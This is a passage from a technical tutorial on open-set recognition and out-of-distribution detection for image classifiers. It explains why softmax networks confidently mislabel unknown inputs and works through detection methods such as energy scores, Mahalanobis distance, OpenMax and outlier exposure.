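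These results show that the ordinary SVM accepts too many inputs, but they don't show how much the second plane contributes. The method also moves the first plane, typically closer to the training examples, and a stricter threshold could move the plane of an ordinary SVM in the same way. The target images also came from one collection and the others from another, so a classifier could score better by telling the collections apart.

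### Rejecting, labelling and learning

Open-set recognition stops once the program has rejected an input that fits no known class. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2015) added two steps: people label the rejected inputs, and the system learns the new classes without retraining from the beginning. If the system knows 50 classes and people find three more among the rejected images, it learns those three and repeats the process with 53. In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) later looked for ways to do without the human labels.

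The system must limit open space risk while the list of classes grows. Bendale and Boult proved that this is possible with scores that fall as an input moves away from the training examples. The result also holds for a sum of several such scores, as long as none has a negative weight. For any level of open space risk, including zero, some threshold on the score keeps the risk at or below that level.

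In the proof, raising the threshold shrinks the region where a falling score still exceeds it towards the training examples, until none of the region is in open space. A sum of scores involves a finite number of such regions, which together still cover only a limited space near the data. A second theorem extends the result to scores computed after a linear transformation has compressed the measurements into fewer dimensions. This guarantee is weaker, because a small risk in the compressed space may correspond to a risk in the original space that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions removed.

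Bendale and Boult warn that at the zero-risk threshold "there may be minimal or no generalization ability". In the extreme case, a program has zero open space risk because it answers "dog" only for exact copies of its training photographs, but it also rejects every new photograph of a dog. The theorem guarantees that a safe threshold exists, but engineers still have to test whether any safe threshold is useful.

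They add that many classifiers with a reject option do not limit open space risk. An SVM that rejects inputs close to its boundary will reject a picture that could be a cat or a dog, but it still labels everything far from the boundary, where its score is highest. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) puts this as "uncertain is not unknown", and Mahdavi and Carvalho make the same point about Chow's reject option, an older rule for rejecting ambiguous inputs.

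Bendale and Boult's own classifier, Nearest Non-Outlier, stores the average of each class's training examples. An input's score for a class falls linearly with its distance from that class's average and reaches zero at a fixed distance τ. If an input is farther than τ from every average, the classifier returns "unknown". It can add a class quickly by computing one more average. To choose τ, Bendale and Boult held back some training classes to stand in for unknown ones.

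They tested it on ImageNet, with 500 classes as known and 500 as unknown. When all the test classes were known, it performed about as well as the ordinary nearest-average classifier. In the largest test, with all 1,000 classes, it did almost 74% better. A large gap was to be expected, because the ordinary classifier can't reject anything and so gets every unknown image wrong. On 50 known classes, before any new ones were added, the 1-vs-set machine slightly outperformed it at open-set recognition. The experiment also supplied perfect labels for each new class and did not feed the rejected images back into training, so it tested the parts of the loop without running the full loop.

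### Distributions instead of classes

A separate line of research began in 2016 with a baseline that uses the largest softmax probability as a detection score. Its researchers ask whether an input is out-of-distribution, while open-set researchers ask whether it belongs to an unknown class.

The two vocabularies soon mixed. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) describes the closed-world assumption as the belief that a model will only receive data from the same distribution as its training data. A blurred image of a dog violates the assumption under this definition, even though "dog" is a known class, but not under Scheirer and colleagues' definition.

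*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, placed open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection in a single framework. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* studied them together in 2024. Combining the two makes methods easier to compare, but a reader who finds "closed world" in a recent paper has to check whether it refers to a list of classes or to a source of data.

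### How well does the analogy with logic hold?

For the cat-and-dog program, the counterpart of domain closure is the statement

$$\forall x\,(\text{Cat}(x) \vee \text{Dog}(x))$$

which says that every input is a cat or a dog. The softmax formula has this assumption built in, and as Bendale and Boult note, its probabilities therefore keep changing as engineers add classes. Bayes' rule does not solve the problem, since, as Mahdavi and Carvalho point out, it would need a probability for all the unknown classes.

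Reiter's closed-world rule, taken alone, gives a better answer for the airplane than a closed-world classifier does. If a database proves neither that the picture shows a cat nor that it shows a dog, the rule implies that it shows neither, which is correct. Adding the statement that everything is a cat or a dog leads to a contradiction, just as "*Pa* or *Pb*" did. A classifier avoids the contradiction by choosing the class with the higher score. Its error therefore comes from treating the list of classes as complete, not from Reiter's rule about missing facts.

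An open-world logic program needs no added mechanism for unknowns, because it treats a statement as unknown whenever the stored facts neither prove nor disprove it. A softmax classifier has no built-in "unknown" output, so engineers have to add one.

The word also changed meaning in the move to machine learning. An open-world database that leaves open whether *d* teaches B implies nothing about *d*. An open-set classifier that returns "unknown" for the airplane implies that the picture shows neither a cat nor a dog. The basis for this conclusion is that the picture failed to match either class, which is close to Clark's negation as failure. The conclusion is also provisional, because Bendale and Boult's system no longer returns "unknown" for the same picture once it has learned the class "airplane". In open-world logic, adding facts never invalidates a conclusion, so in this respect open-world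 recognition works more like closed-world reasoning.

An inference from a failed search is only as reliable as the search. Clark's rule depends on complete definitions. A classifier that rejects whatever does not match a known class no longer needs a complete list of classes, but it does need training examples that cover most of what each known class can look like. If it was trained only on sharp photos of dogs, it may fail to match a blurred one and wrongly return "unknown".

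## Why does an ordinary classifier give an unknown input a confident label?

Ordinary classifiers often give high scores to inputs that match no known class, which makes those inputs hard to reject. The causes are the softmax formula, the way a network's scores grow far from its training data, and what training rewards.

### Softmax compares the known classes only with each other

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an input the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top class gets a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Multiplying the logits by five, to 10, 5 and 0, keeps the classes in the same order and the logits in the same proportions, but raises the top class's probability to 22,026 / 22,176, or 0.99.

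Training encourages large logits. The usual training penalty is $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. If the top class is correct, the penalty is 0.41 for the first set of logits and 0.007 for the second. A network that already labels its training examples correctly can therefore reduce the penalty further by scaling up its logits. The penalty does not stop the logits of unknown inputs from growing too.

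The formula also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, because the common factor $e^{-10}$ cancels. If very negative logits for all three classes mean that none of them fits, the probabilities don't show it. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, point out that an image can raise one class's probability merely by lowering the logits of the others.

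*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tests how much the formula matters. Shah trained a small image network to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy", with 93% accuracy averaged over the classes. With the largest softmax probability as the detection score, AUROC was 0.48 for photographs of cars and 0.42 for photographs of flowers, both worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

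Shah then replaced the softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, which can all be low at once, and retrained the network. AUROC rose to 0.75 for cars and 0.79 for flowers. That fits the view that softmax is part of the problem, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the leaves still accepted 90% of the cars. Shah also applied a score that keeps the overall level of the logits to the original network, and AUROC hardly changed (0.52 for cars and 0.40 for flowers). In that network, at least, the logits contained little information about unknown inputs for the softmax to discard.

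### Confidence far from the training data

A linear classifier has a high open space risk because it labels everything on one side of its boundary "dog". Its confidence also increases with distance from the boundary. With two classes, the softmax probability of "dog" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

where *d* is the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit. In a linear classifier, *d* is proportional to the distance from the boundary. If a typical training dog has *d* = 1, its probability is 0.73. An input ten times as far from the boundary has *d* = 10 and a probability of 0.99995, although it may look nothing like a dog.

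Neural networks can bend the boundary around the training data, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of them still gives confident labels far from that data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A network built from ReLUs and linear steps divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

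Their proof follows a ray that starts at zero, which for photographs is an all-black image, and passes through some input *x*. Points on the ray have the form α*x*, and α grows along it. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class *k* is

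$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

where the slope $s_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others by an ever larger margin, and its softmax probability approaches one.

Suppose the "cat" logit has a slope of 0.5 and a constant of 0 in the last region, while the "dog" logit has a slope of 0.3 and a constant of 2. At α = 10 both logits are 5, so each label has a probability of 0.5. At α = 20 the logits are 10 and 8, and the probability of "cat" is 0.88. At α = 50 they are 25 and 17, and the probability of "cat" is 0.9997.

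The theorem has conditions:

- The network must consist of piecewise linear steps. Ordinary convolutional and residual image networks with ReLUs qualify.
- Within a region, no two classes may have logits that differ only by a constant. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition everywhere.
- The result holds for almost every direction. The exceptions are rays on which two classes tie for the largest slope.
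- Inputs must be able to grow without limit.

Real photographs don't meet the last condition, because pixel values have a maximum. To measure how far an input has to be scaled, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, about 8 and 10 for two trained on small colour photographs, and 28 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers moved those values back into the range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

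Unscaled noise had a weaker effect. The digit network's confidence averaged 46% on noise, compared with 99% on real digits, while one of the photograph networks averaged 83% on noise and 95% on its own test images. The theorem explains what happens in the limit but does not predict how confident a network will be about an ordinary photograph of an airplane.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. This raised the median factor from 8 to 45 for one of the photograph networks and left it at about 10 for the other, but the theorem still applies further out. They conclude that only a different architecture can remove the effect, and they prove that an older one, the radial basis function network, does. Each logit in that network is a sum of bumps centred on training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so all the logits approach zero far from the data, and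 the cat-and-dog program would give each class a probability of 0.5. The theorem also does not cover vision transformers, a newer design whose smooth activation functions and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear.

### Training rewards only features that separate the known classes

A network can also confidently mislabel an unknown object when it represents that object as close to the training data. Before computing its logits, the network reduces an image to a list of numbers called features. Training improves these features only as far as they help separate the known classes, so the cat-and-dog program's training did not require it to learn features that distinguish an airplane from a cat.

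Li and colleagues tested this by training a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then giving it images of dogs. The features of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats, since nothing in training required the network to separate the two. A detection score based on distance from the training features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

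The overlap also occurs in networks with far more than three classes. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, including two vision transformers, and trained a linear classifier on their features for both known and unknown images. Real detectors lack this advantage, because nobody has examples of the unknown classes in advance. Even so, the classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets of unknown images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features, but the result doesn't establish that, because a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't. It does suggest that much of the needed information is missing from the features or hard to extract.

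Even when the features do differ between known and unknown inputs, it may be impossible to know which ones to use. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features most useful for detecting a particular set of unknown images, a distance-based detector's AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But in one of the vision transformers, the best combinations for one unknown set made detection worse on others.

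In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose the attenuation hypothesis, which is that some useful information survives until a network's last step and is lost there. That step computes each logit as a weighted sum of the network's features. A network trained to tell cats from dogs might have a feature that responds to wheels. Wheels don't help with that task, so training may leave the feature with a weight of 0.01. If the network is given a picture of a toy dog on wheels, the feature may have a value of 10, but it adds only 0.1 to a logit, and the ears and snout decide the label. In their experiments, a detector that used features from both before and after the weighting worked better than one that used either alone.

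Their proposal builds on the familiarity hypothesis, the idea that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features but not to the presence of new ones. The toy dog has every familiar feature, so such a detector accepts it. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that methods of this kind consistently miss anomalies made up of new features, and that they miss fewer when they also take into account what the familiar features don't explain.

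The right fix depends on which explanation applies. If the network computes a wheel feature but does not use it, engineers can recover the information with a better detection score. If the network never learned to represent wheels, they have to change the training.

### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

The best-known demonstration of confident error is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). It tested two existing networks, LeNet, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, and a version of AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. An evolutionary algorithm made small random changes to images and kept each new image that received a higher confidence for some class than any earlier image had. One version of the algorithm changed pixels independently, which produced something like television static, and the other changed a formula that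 generated regular patterns.

With LeNet, both the static and the pattern versions produced images that no person would read as digits, and the median confidence was 99.99% by 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the thousand classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. With patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

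The patterns show which features the network relied on. The image labelled "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish. To get a confident label, an image needed only the features that distinguish one class from the others. Many patterns also repeated the same element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that the network treated repeated copies as further evidence for the label.

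A second network with the same design and training data but a different random start gave about 64% of the ImageNet patterns the same label, though usually with less confidence, so the images were not entirely specific to one network. Adding 9,000 of the images to AlexNet's training data as an extra class lowered the median confidence for newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%, but LeNet was as easy to fool after fifteen rounds of such retraining as before.

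These images were found by searching for inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence, so they show that confident errors exist, but not how often a user would encounter one. In Bendale and Boult's examples, two evolved images received softmax probabilities of 1.0 for "baseball" and 0.98 for "hammerhead shark". A real photograph of rocks, also labelled "baseball", received 0.15, and a photograph of a fish outside the classifier's known classes, labelled "hammerhead", received 0.25.

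Both networks in the 2014 experiment are old, but similar searches also produced confident labels on later ones. Hein and colleagues started from noise and searched for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence reached 100% on all four networks they tested, including three with the newer ResNet design. Li and colleagues found the overlap between known and unknown features in both ResNets and vision transformers, and argue that larger models and more data do not fix it because the training objective stays the same. So the cause Nguyen and colleagues identified is still present in fairly recent classifiers, even if AlexNet's numbers do not apply to them.

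### Uncertain is not unknown

Terrance Boult and colleagues argue in *Learning and the Unknown* that rejecting uncertain inputs is not enough, because a classifier can give an unknown input a high score. Among the ten photographs in the first section, the unknown fox scored 0.96, while the known cat and dog on the sofa scored only 0.56.

Probability theory explains the mismatch. If "listed" means that an input belongs to one of the known classes, the probability that it shows a cat is

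$$P(\text{cat} \mid x) = P(\text{cat} \mid x, \text{listed}) \times P(\text{listed} \mid x)$$

A softmax classifier estimates only the first factor. Every training example belongs to a listed class, so the second factor is always one in training, and the classifier gets no evidence about when it should be lower. For the airplane, the first factor is 0.88, but if the second were 0.01, the probability of "cat" would be less than 0.01. The first factor is needed to reject ambiguous inputs, and the second is needed to reject novel ones.

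A low softmax probability is a reason to suspect that an input is unknown, although a high one is poor evidence that it is known. One of Hein and colleagues' networks for classifying photographs averaged 95% confidence on known classes and between 74% and 80% on four other collections of images. Confidence probably falls because an unfamiliar object often has only some of the features of a known class, which leaves the logits closer together. Li and colleagues, among the strongest critics of such scores, accept that the largest softmax probability remains competitive with more complicated scores. Bendale and Boult reject uncertain inputs as well as those they estimate to be unknown. An unlisted kind of shark, for instance, may produce nearly the same pattern of scores as a listed one, but weaker.

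### Calibration and more training data

An obvious remedy for overconfidence is to correct the probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it correctly labels 90% of the inputs to which it assigns 90% confidence. A common way to calibrate a network is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number *T*, chosen using held-out examples of the known classes. With *T* = 5, the logits 10, 5 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.99 to 0.67.

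Dividing the logits lowers the confidence of known inputs too. In the cat-and-dog program, the airplane scores 0.88 and one real dog scores 0.85. With *T* = 2 they score 0.73 and 0.70, so the airplane still scores higher than the dog. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the inputs, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. With more classes the order can change, and some detectors make use of this, but a temperature chosen for calibration may not improve the order.

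Temperature scaling only moves the overconfidence farther from the data. In the earlier ray example, the probability of "cat" reached 0.9997 at α = 50. With *T* = 5, it reaches the same value at α = 210. Hein and colleagues note that no fixed temperature prevents this, and that rejecting uncertain inputs does not help either, because the network is confident about inputs this far from the data.

Calibration also applies only to the mix of inputs on which engineers measured it. Suppose a calibrated program labels 100 photographs of cats and dogs with 90% confidence and gets 90 right. If users then send 100 photographs of unknown objects and the program labels those with 90% confidence too, it is correct on 90 of the 200, or 45%, even though its calibration on cats and dogs hasn't changed.

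Training on more photographs of cats and dogs can make the network label those animals more accurately, because the new photographs can include breeds and lighting conditions it had not seen. But the network still learns features that separate cats from dogs, and the added photographs contain no evidence about airplanes. The conditions of the theorem about ReLU networks do not include the amount of training data, so a network that meets them after a thousand photographs will usually still meet them after a billion.

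Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it had few training images. AlexNet, which had over twenty times as many, was harder to fool with static, but the two networks also differed in design, image size and number of classes. Within ImageNet, the hardest classes to imitate were breeds of dog and cat. The researchers offer two explanations. ImageNet has many photographs of these animals, which may have made the network's features for them more reliable. It also divides them into many similar classes, and an image cannot get a high softmax probability for one spaniel if it resembles another spaniel just as much.

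The second explanation is about adding classes rather than more examples of the same ones. Adding "car" to the cat-and-dog program would make wheels a useful feature to learn. The program might then label the toy dog less confidently, but it would still have to call it a cat, a dog or a car.

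## How can a classifier be made to detect and reject unknown inputs?

Most methods reject an input if its detection score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers score known inputs held back from training and choose a value that accepts most of them, usually 95%. With 1,000 held-out photographs, the threshold would be the 51st-lowest score, so the classifier would accept 950 photographs and reject 50.

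The photographs have to be held out because a network usually gives its own training images higher scores than new images of the same classes. A threshold set on the training images would probably reject more than 5% of new known ones. Engineers can set the threshold without any unknown inputs, but it then controls only how many known inputs the program rejects. Conformal methods turn this control into a formal guarantee. The number of unknown inputs the program accepts depends on the score.

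*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) divides methods for detecting unknown inputs into two groups. Some change the network's training. Others, called post-hoc methods, add a score to a trained network, which makes them easier to adopt.

### Scores from the network's outputs

The score in the earlier cat-and-dog examples was the largest softmax probability:

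$$s(x) = \max_k p_k$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the network's highest class probability as a score and rejecting inputs that fall below a threshold, as a baseline for later methods to beat. The probability is misleading as a measure of confidence, since the paper's digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91%. But a threshold needs only the order of the scores, and a random real digit still scored higher than a random noise image in 90% of pairs. The score is meant to catch unknown inputs that leave the network undecided between known classes. It also tends to be low for known inputs that the network mislabels, so one cannot tell from a rejection whether the input was unknown or only hard to classify.

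The largest softmax probability works less well when a network has hundreds of classes, many of them similar. A clear photograph of one breed of dog may fit three breeds almost equally well, which leaves each with a probability of about a third. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the largest logit, $\max_k z_k$, which does not fall when a second class also fits. The largest logit also suits networks that can give a picture several labels, for which the softmax makes no sense. The paper also applies it to parts of images, to mark an unfamiliar object in a street scene. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the other large logits also help. Its method finds which ones are useful for a particular network and combines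 them with the maximum.

The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its usual form, as

$$s(x) = \ln\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, also called the log-sum-exp. Following the convention in physics, energy is the negative of this score, so familiar inputs have low energy and a high score.

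The three scores treat the following sets of logits differently:

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 10 | 10.01 |
| 5, 0, −5 | 0.993 | 5 | 5.01 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.500 | 10 | 10.69 |

The first two rows have identical softmax probabilities because their logits differ only by a constant. The other two scores keep that difference. The third row could come from a picture that two known classes fit equally well, such as the one of the cat and dog on the sofa. It has the lowest softmax probability of the three but the highest energy score, so a program that uses the energy score would accept it.

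Liu and colleagues express the relation between the scores as an identity:

$$\ln \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Known inputs tend to have both a larger top logit and a larger log-sum-exp. The log of the softmax score is the difference between the two, so it loses much of the signal. In one example, a photograph from a known class and an image of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores, which use only the log-sum-exp, were 11.19 and 7.11.

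They argue that ordinary training raises the energy score of known inputs, because each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and the log-sum-exp mostly follows the largest logit. This argument is incomplete because the training penalty depends only on the softmax probabilities. If the first class is correct, the penalty is the same for the first two rows of the table, so it doesn't force the network to give known inputs the higher logits. Networks often, but not always, do so anyway. In Shah's apple-leaf network, a score that kept the overall level of the logits hardly helped.

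All these scores require almost no computation, but they depend on the logits, so they cannot recover information that the network's last step has discarded.

### Distances between features

Another group of scores compares an input's features, the numbers from which the network computes its logits, with those of the training examples. These scores are meant to catch inputs that the network labels confidently even though their features differ from those of every known class.

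The best-known is the Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Engineers pass the training images through the network and compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class *c*. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector of a new input, its score is

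$$s(x) = -\min_c\, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

The expression after the minimum is a squared distance that gives less weight to deviations in features that vary a lot among known inputs. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 1. An input that differs from the class average by 6 in the first feature has a squared distance of (6/3)² = 4. An input that differs by only 4 in the second has a squared distance of (4/1)² = 16, so it is less familiar.

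The full method has two further steps. Before computing the score, it changes every pixel slightly to bring the input closer to the nearest class average. This is meant to improve the scores of known inputs more than those of unknown ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* uses a similar change, together with temperature scaling, to make the softmax score better at separating the two. The full method also computes a score at several layers of the network and adds them up with weights from a logistic regression. Fitting those weights requires examples of inputs to reject as well as inputs to accept, so known data alone is not enough for this version.

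The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a single cloud with roughly the same shape as the others. Suppose the dogs in the training data form two groups, with values near −5 and 5 on some feature. Their average is 0, where there are no dogs, but an input at 0 would get the best possible score.

A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by storing the training features and measuring the distance from a new input to the closest ones. A common version uses the distance to the *k*-th closest, so a single stray training example can't make an input look familiar. The input at 0 is now 5 away from the nearest dog. But Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that engineers have to store and search a set of feature vectors that grows with the training data.

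Their own method is a compromise. They divide each class's training examples into clusters and record the smallest and largest value of every feature in each cluster. Each cluster's intervals form a box. In the simplest version of the score, the program counts how many of an input's features fall outside each box for the predicted class and keeps the lowest count. A score of zero means the input fits inside at least one box.

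An image network runs the same feature detector at many positions in the picture. Yahiaoui and colleagues summarise each detector by its minimum, its maximum and the share of positions where it is active. This lets them monitor several layers without recording every position. An earlier version monitored one layer and could only accept or reject an input, whereas a count lets engineers set a threshold.

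If no training dog had wheels, the toy dog on wheels from the previous section would fall outside the interval for the wheel feature, even if that feature has almost no influence on the logits. In the simplest version, this adds only one to the count, however large the feature's value. A photograph of a real dog may also fall just outside a few intervals, so one unusual feature may not be enough to reject an input.

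A classifier can also use distances to compare classes. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) describes a rule that divides the distance to the nearest training example by the distance to the nearest example of a different class. A dog 2 away from a training dog and 10 away from a training cat has a ratio of 0.2. An airplane 30 away from one and 33 away from the other has a ratio of 0.91. The program rejects inputs with ratios close to one. The ratio approaches one far from all the data, so the rule limits open space risk. An input halfway between a cat and a dog also has a ratio of one, so the rule rejects ambiguous inputs as well as distant ones.

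Before deep networks became common, researchers often built open-set classifiers from SVMs, one for each class. If every SVM answers "no", the program returns "unknown". With the popular radial basis function kernel, the SVM for dogs answers "dog" when

$$\sum_i y_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x \rVert^2} + b > 0$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if training example $x_i$ shows a dog and −1 otherwise, $\alpha_i$ is a weight found in training, γ is a positive constant, and *b* is a constant called the bias. Far from all the training examples, every exponential approaches zero and only *b* remains. Mendes Júnior and colleagues proved that the region labelled "dog" is therefore bounded if and only if *b* is negative. With *b* = 0.1, the SVM would label every input far enough from the training examples a dog. Ordinary training can make *b* positive or negative, so Mendes Júnior and colleagues add a term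 to the training objective to push *b* below zero.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaces the softmax with a formula that has an extra output for "unknown". It relies on the pattern of all the logits. In a network with a thousand classes, a photograph of a great white shark also raises the logits for tiger sharks and hammerheads, but not those for birds or baseballs. An image evolved to fool the network may have a very high logit for "baseball" without the pattern that real baseballs produce.

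Engineers first prepare two things for each class:

1. They average the logit vectors of all the training images of the class that the network labelled correctly.
2. They measure how far each of those images lies from the average, keep the largest distances (20 in Bendale and Boult's experiments), and fit a Weibull distribution to them.

The Weibull is a standard distribution for extreme values, and the largest distances show how far a genuine member of the class can stray. The fitted curve turns a distance *d* into an estimate of the probability that an input is an outlier for that class:

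$$W(d) = 1 - e^{-((d - \tau)/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

for distances above τ, and zero below it. With τ = 10, λ = 2 and κ = 2, the probability is 0 at a distance of 10, 0.63 at 12 and 0.98 at 14. Each class has its own curve because some classes vary more than others.

For a new input, the program ranks the classes by logit and adjusts the top α of them. The class with rank *i* gets the weight

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, W_i(d_i)$$

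where $d_i$ is the input's distance from that class's average. (The algorithm printed in the paper omits the "1 −" from *W*, which would make close inputs the suspicious ones. Its text calls for the version used here.) The program multiplies each logit by its weight and gives whatever it removes to the unknown class:

$$\hat z_i = \omega_i z_i, \qquad \hat z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_i (1 - \omega_i)\, z_i$$

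Finally, it applies the softmax formula to all *K* + 1 numbers.

Suppose four classes have logits of 8, 4, 2 and 0, and α is 4. An ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.98. OpenMax's result depends on the distances:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | |
| Input far from every class average | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
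| Input close to the average of class 1 only | 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

In the second row, "unknown" has a probability of more than 0.99 and the program rejects the input. In the third row, class 1 has a probability of 0.99 and the input keeps that label. The method works as intended only if the top logits are positive, because reducing a negative logit in this way lowers the number for "unknown".

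To catch cases like the unlisted shark in the previous section, the program also rejects an input if its highest probability is below a second threshold. Engineers choose this threshold, α and the number of distances by testing different values on training images and a sample of images from other classes. OpenMax therefore needs stand-ins for unknown inputs, although it needs no retraining.

Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk. The guarantee concerns distances between logit vectors, so it does not cover an unknown object whose logits resemble those of a known class.

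A known input can also have an unusual pattern. One image in the OpenMax paper shows an agama, a kind of lizard, with a jeep. OpenMax rejected "agama" for the whole image, but accepted "agama" for one crop of it and "jeep" for another. The paper suggests that a rejection can prompt further processing of this sort, or a request for a human label.

### Training with examples of "other"

Engineers can also train the network on examples that belong to none of its classes, such as photographs of furniture, landscapes and vehicles for the cat-and-dog program. They hope it will learn to recognise other objects outside its classes too. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that somebody has to scrape, curate or download this data.

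In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees an outlier. For a known example *x* with label *y* and an outlier *x′*, the training penalty is

$$-\ln p_y(x) + \lambda \left( -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x') \right)$$

The first term is the usual classification penalty. The second is smallest when all *K* probabilities for the outlier are equal. Its weight is λ, which was 0.5 in their experiments with images. If the cat-and-dog program gives an outlier probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, the expression in brackets is 1.12. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the expression falls to its minimum of 0.69. After training, the program compares the largest softmax probability with a threshold, as before.

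How well a classifier detects unknown inputs depends partly on the outliers used in training. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images distorted with added noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Variety helped more than quantity, and 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million worked almost as well as a much larger sample. The outliers also should not be too easy to recognise. In the text experiments, formatting differences could reveal which examples were outliers, so the researchers made the two sets more alike. Giving difficult outliers more weight in training improved detection of the hardest unknown inputs but slightly worsened detection of plain noise.

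Equal probabilities are also the right output for the cat and dog on the sofa, so outlier exposure does not teach the network to distinguish "neither" from "both". Training based on the energy score can leave room for that distinction. If *S* is the energy score, Liu and colleagues add the penalty

$$\max(0,\; a - S(x))^2 + \max(0,\; S(x') - b)^2$$

with *a* larger than *b*. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 5, a known photograph that scores 8 adds 4 to the penalty and an outlier that scores 6 adds 1. A known photograph above 10 or an outlier below 5 adds nothing. The picture of the sofa can keep a high score, with large logits for both animals, while the outliers end up with small logits for both.

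Engineers can instead add "other" as class *K* + 1 and train the network as usual. The network can then return "other" without a threshold. Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) argue in *LORD* that such varied inputs are hard to model as a single class. Chairs, mountains and trucks have little in common, so the network may have difficulty learning features that fit all of them and also fit unlisted objects it has never seen.

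There are two alternatives to putting all outliers in a single "unknown" class. One gives each outlier its own class and reports any of those classes as "unknown". The network then doesn't have to find what chairs and mountains have in common, but 50,000 outliers would require 50,000 extra outputs. The other trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class and uses the outliers only as examples of "no", which tightens the boundary around each known class. A neural network can get a similar effect from a penalty like the one in outlier exposure.

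How well the training outliers represent the unknown inputs a classifier will receive depends on the application. Koch and colleagues contrast an airport face-recognition system, where the same unlisted people may appear repeatedly, with a phone that anyone might pick up. The airport can use photographs of those people as training examples for "other", but the phone's training examples can only stand in for strangers whom nobody has photographed.

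If there is no suitable data, engineers can generate it. Some researchers use generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce artificial images, but these are difficult to train and control. Koch and colleagues use a simpler method called mixup, which blends the features of two examples from different known classes:

$$\tilde f = m f(x_1) + (1 - m) f(x_2), \qquad 0 < m < 1$$

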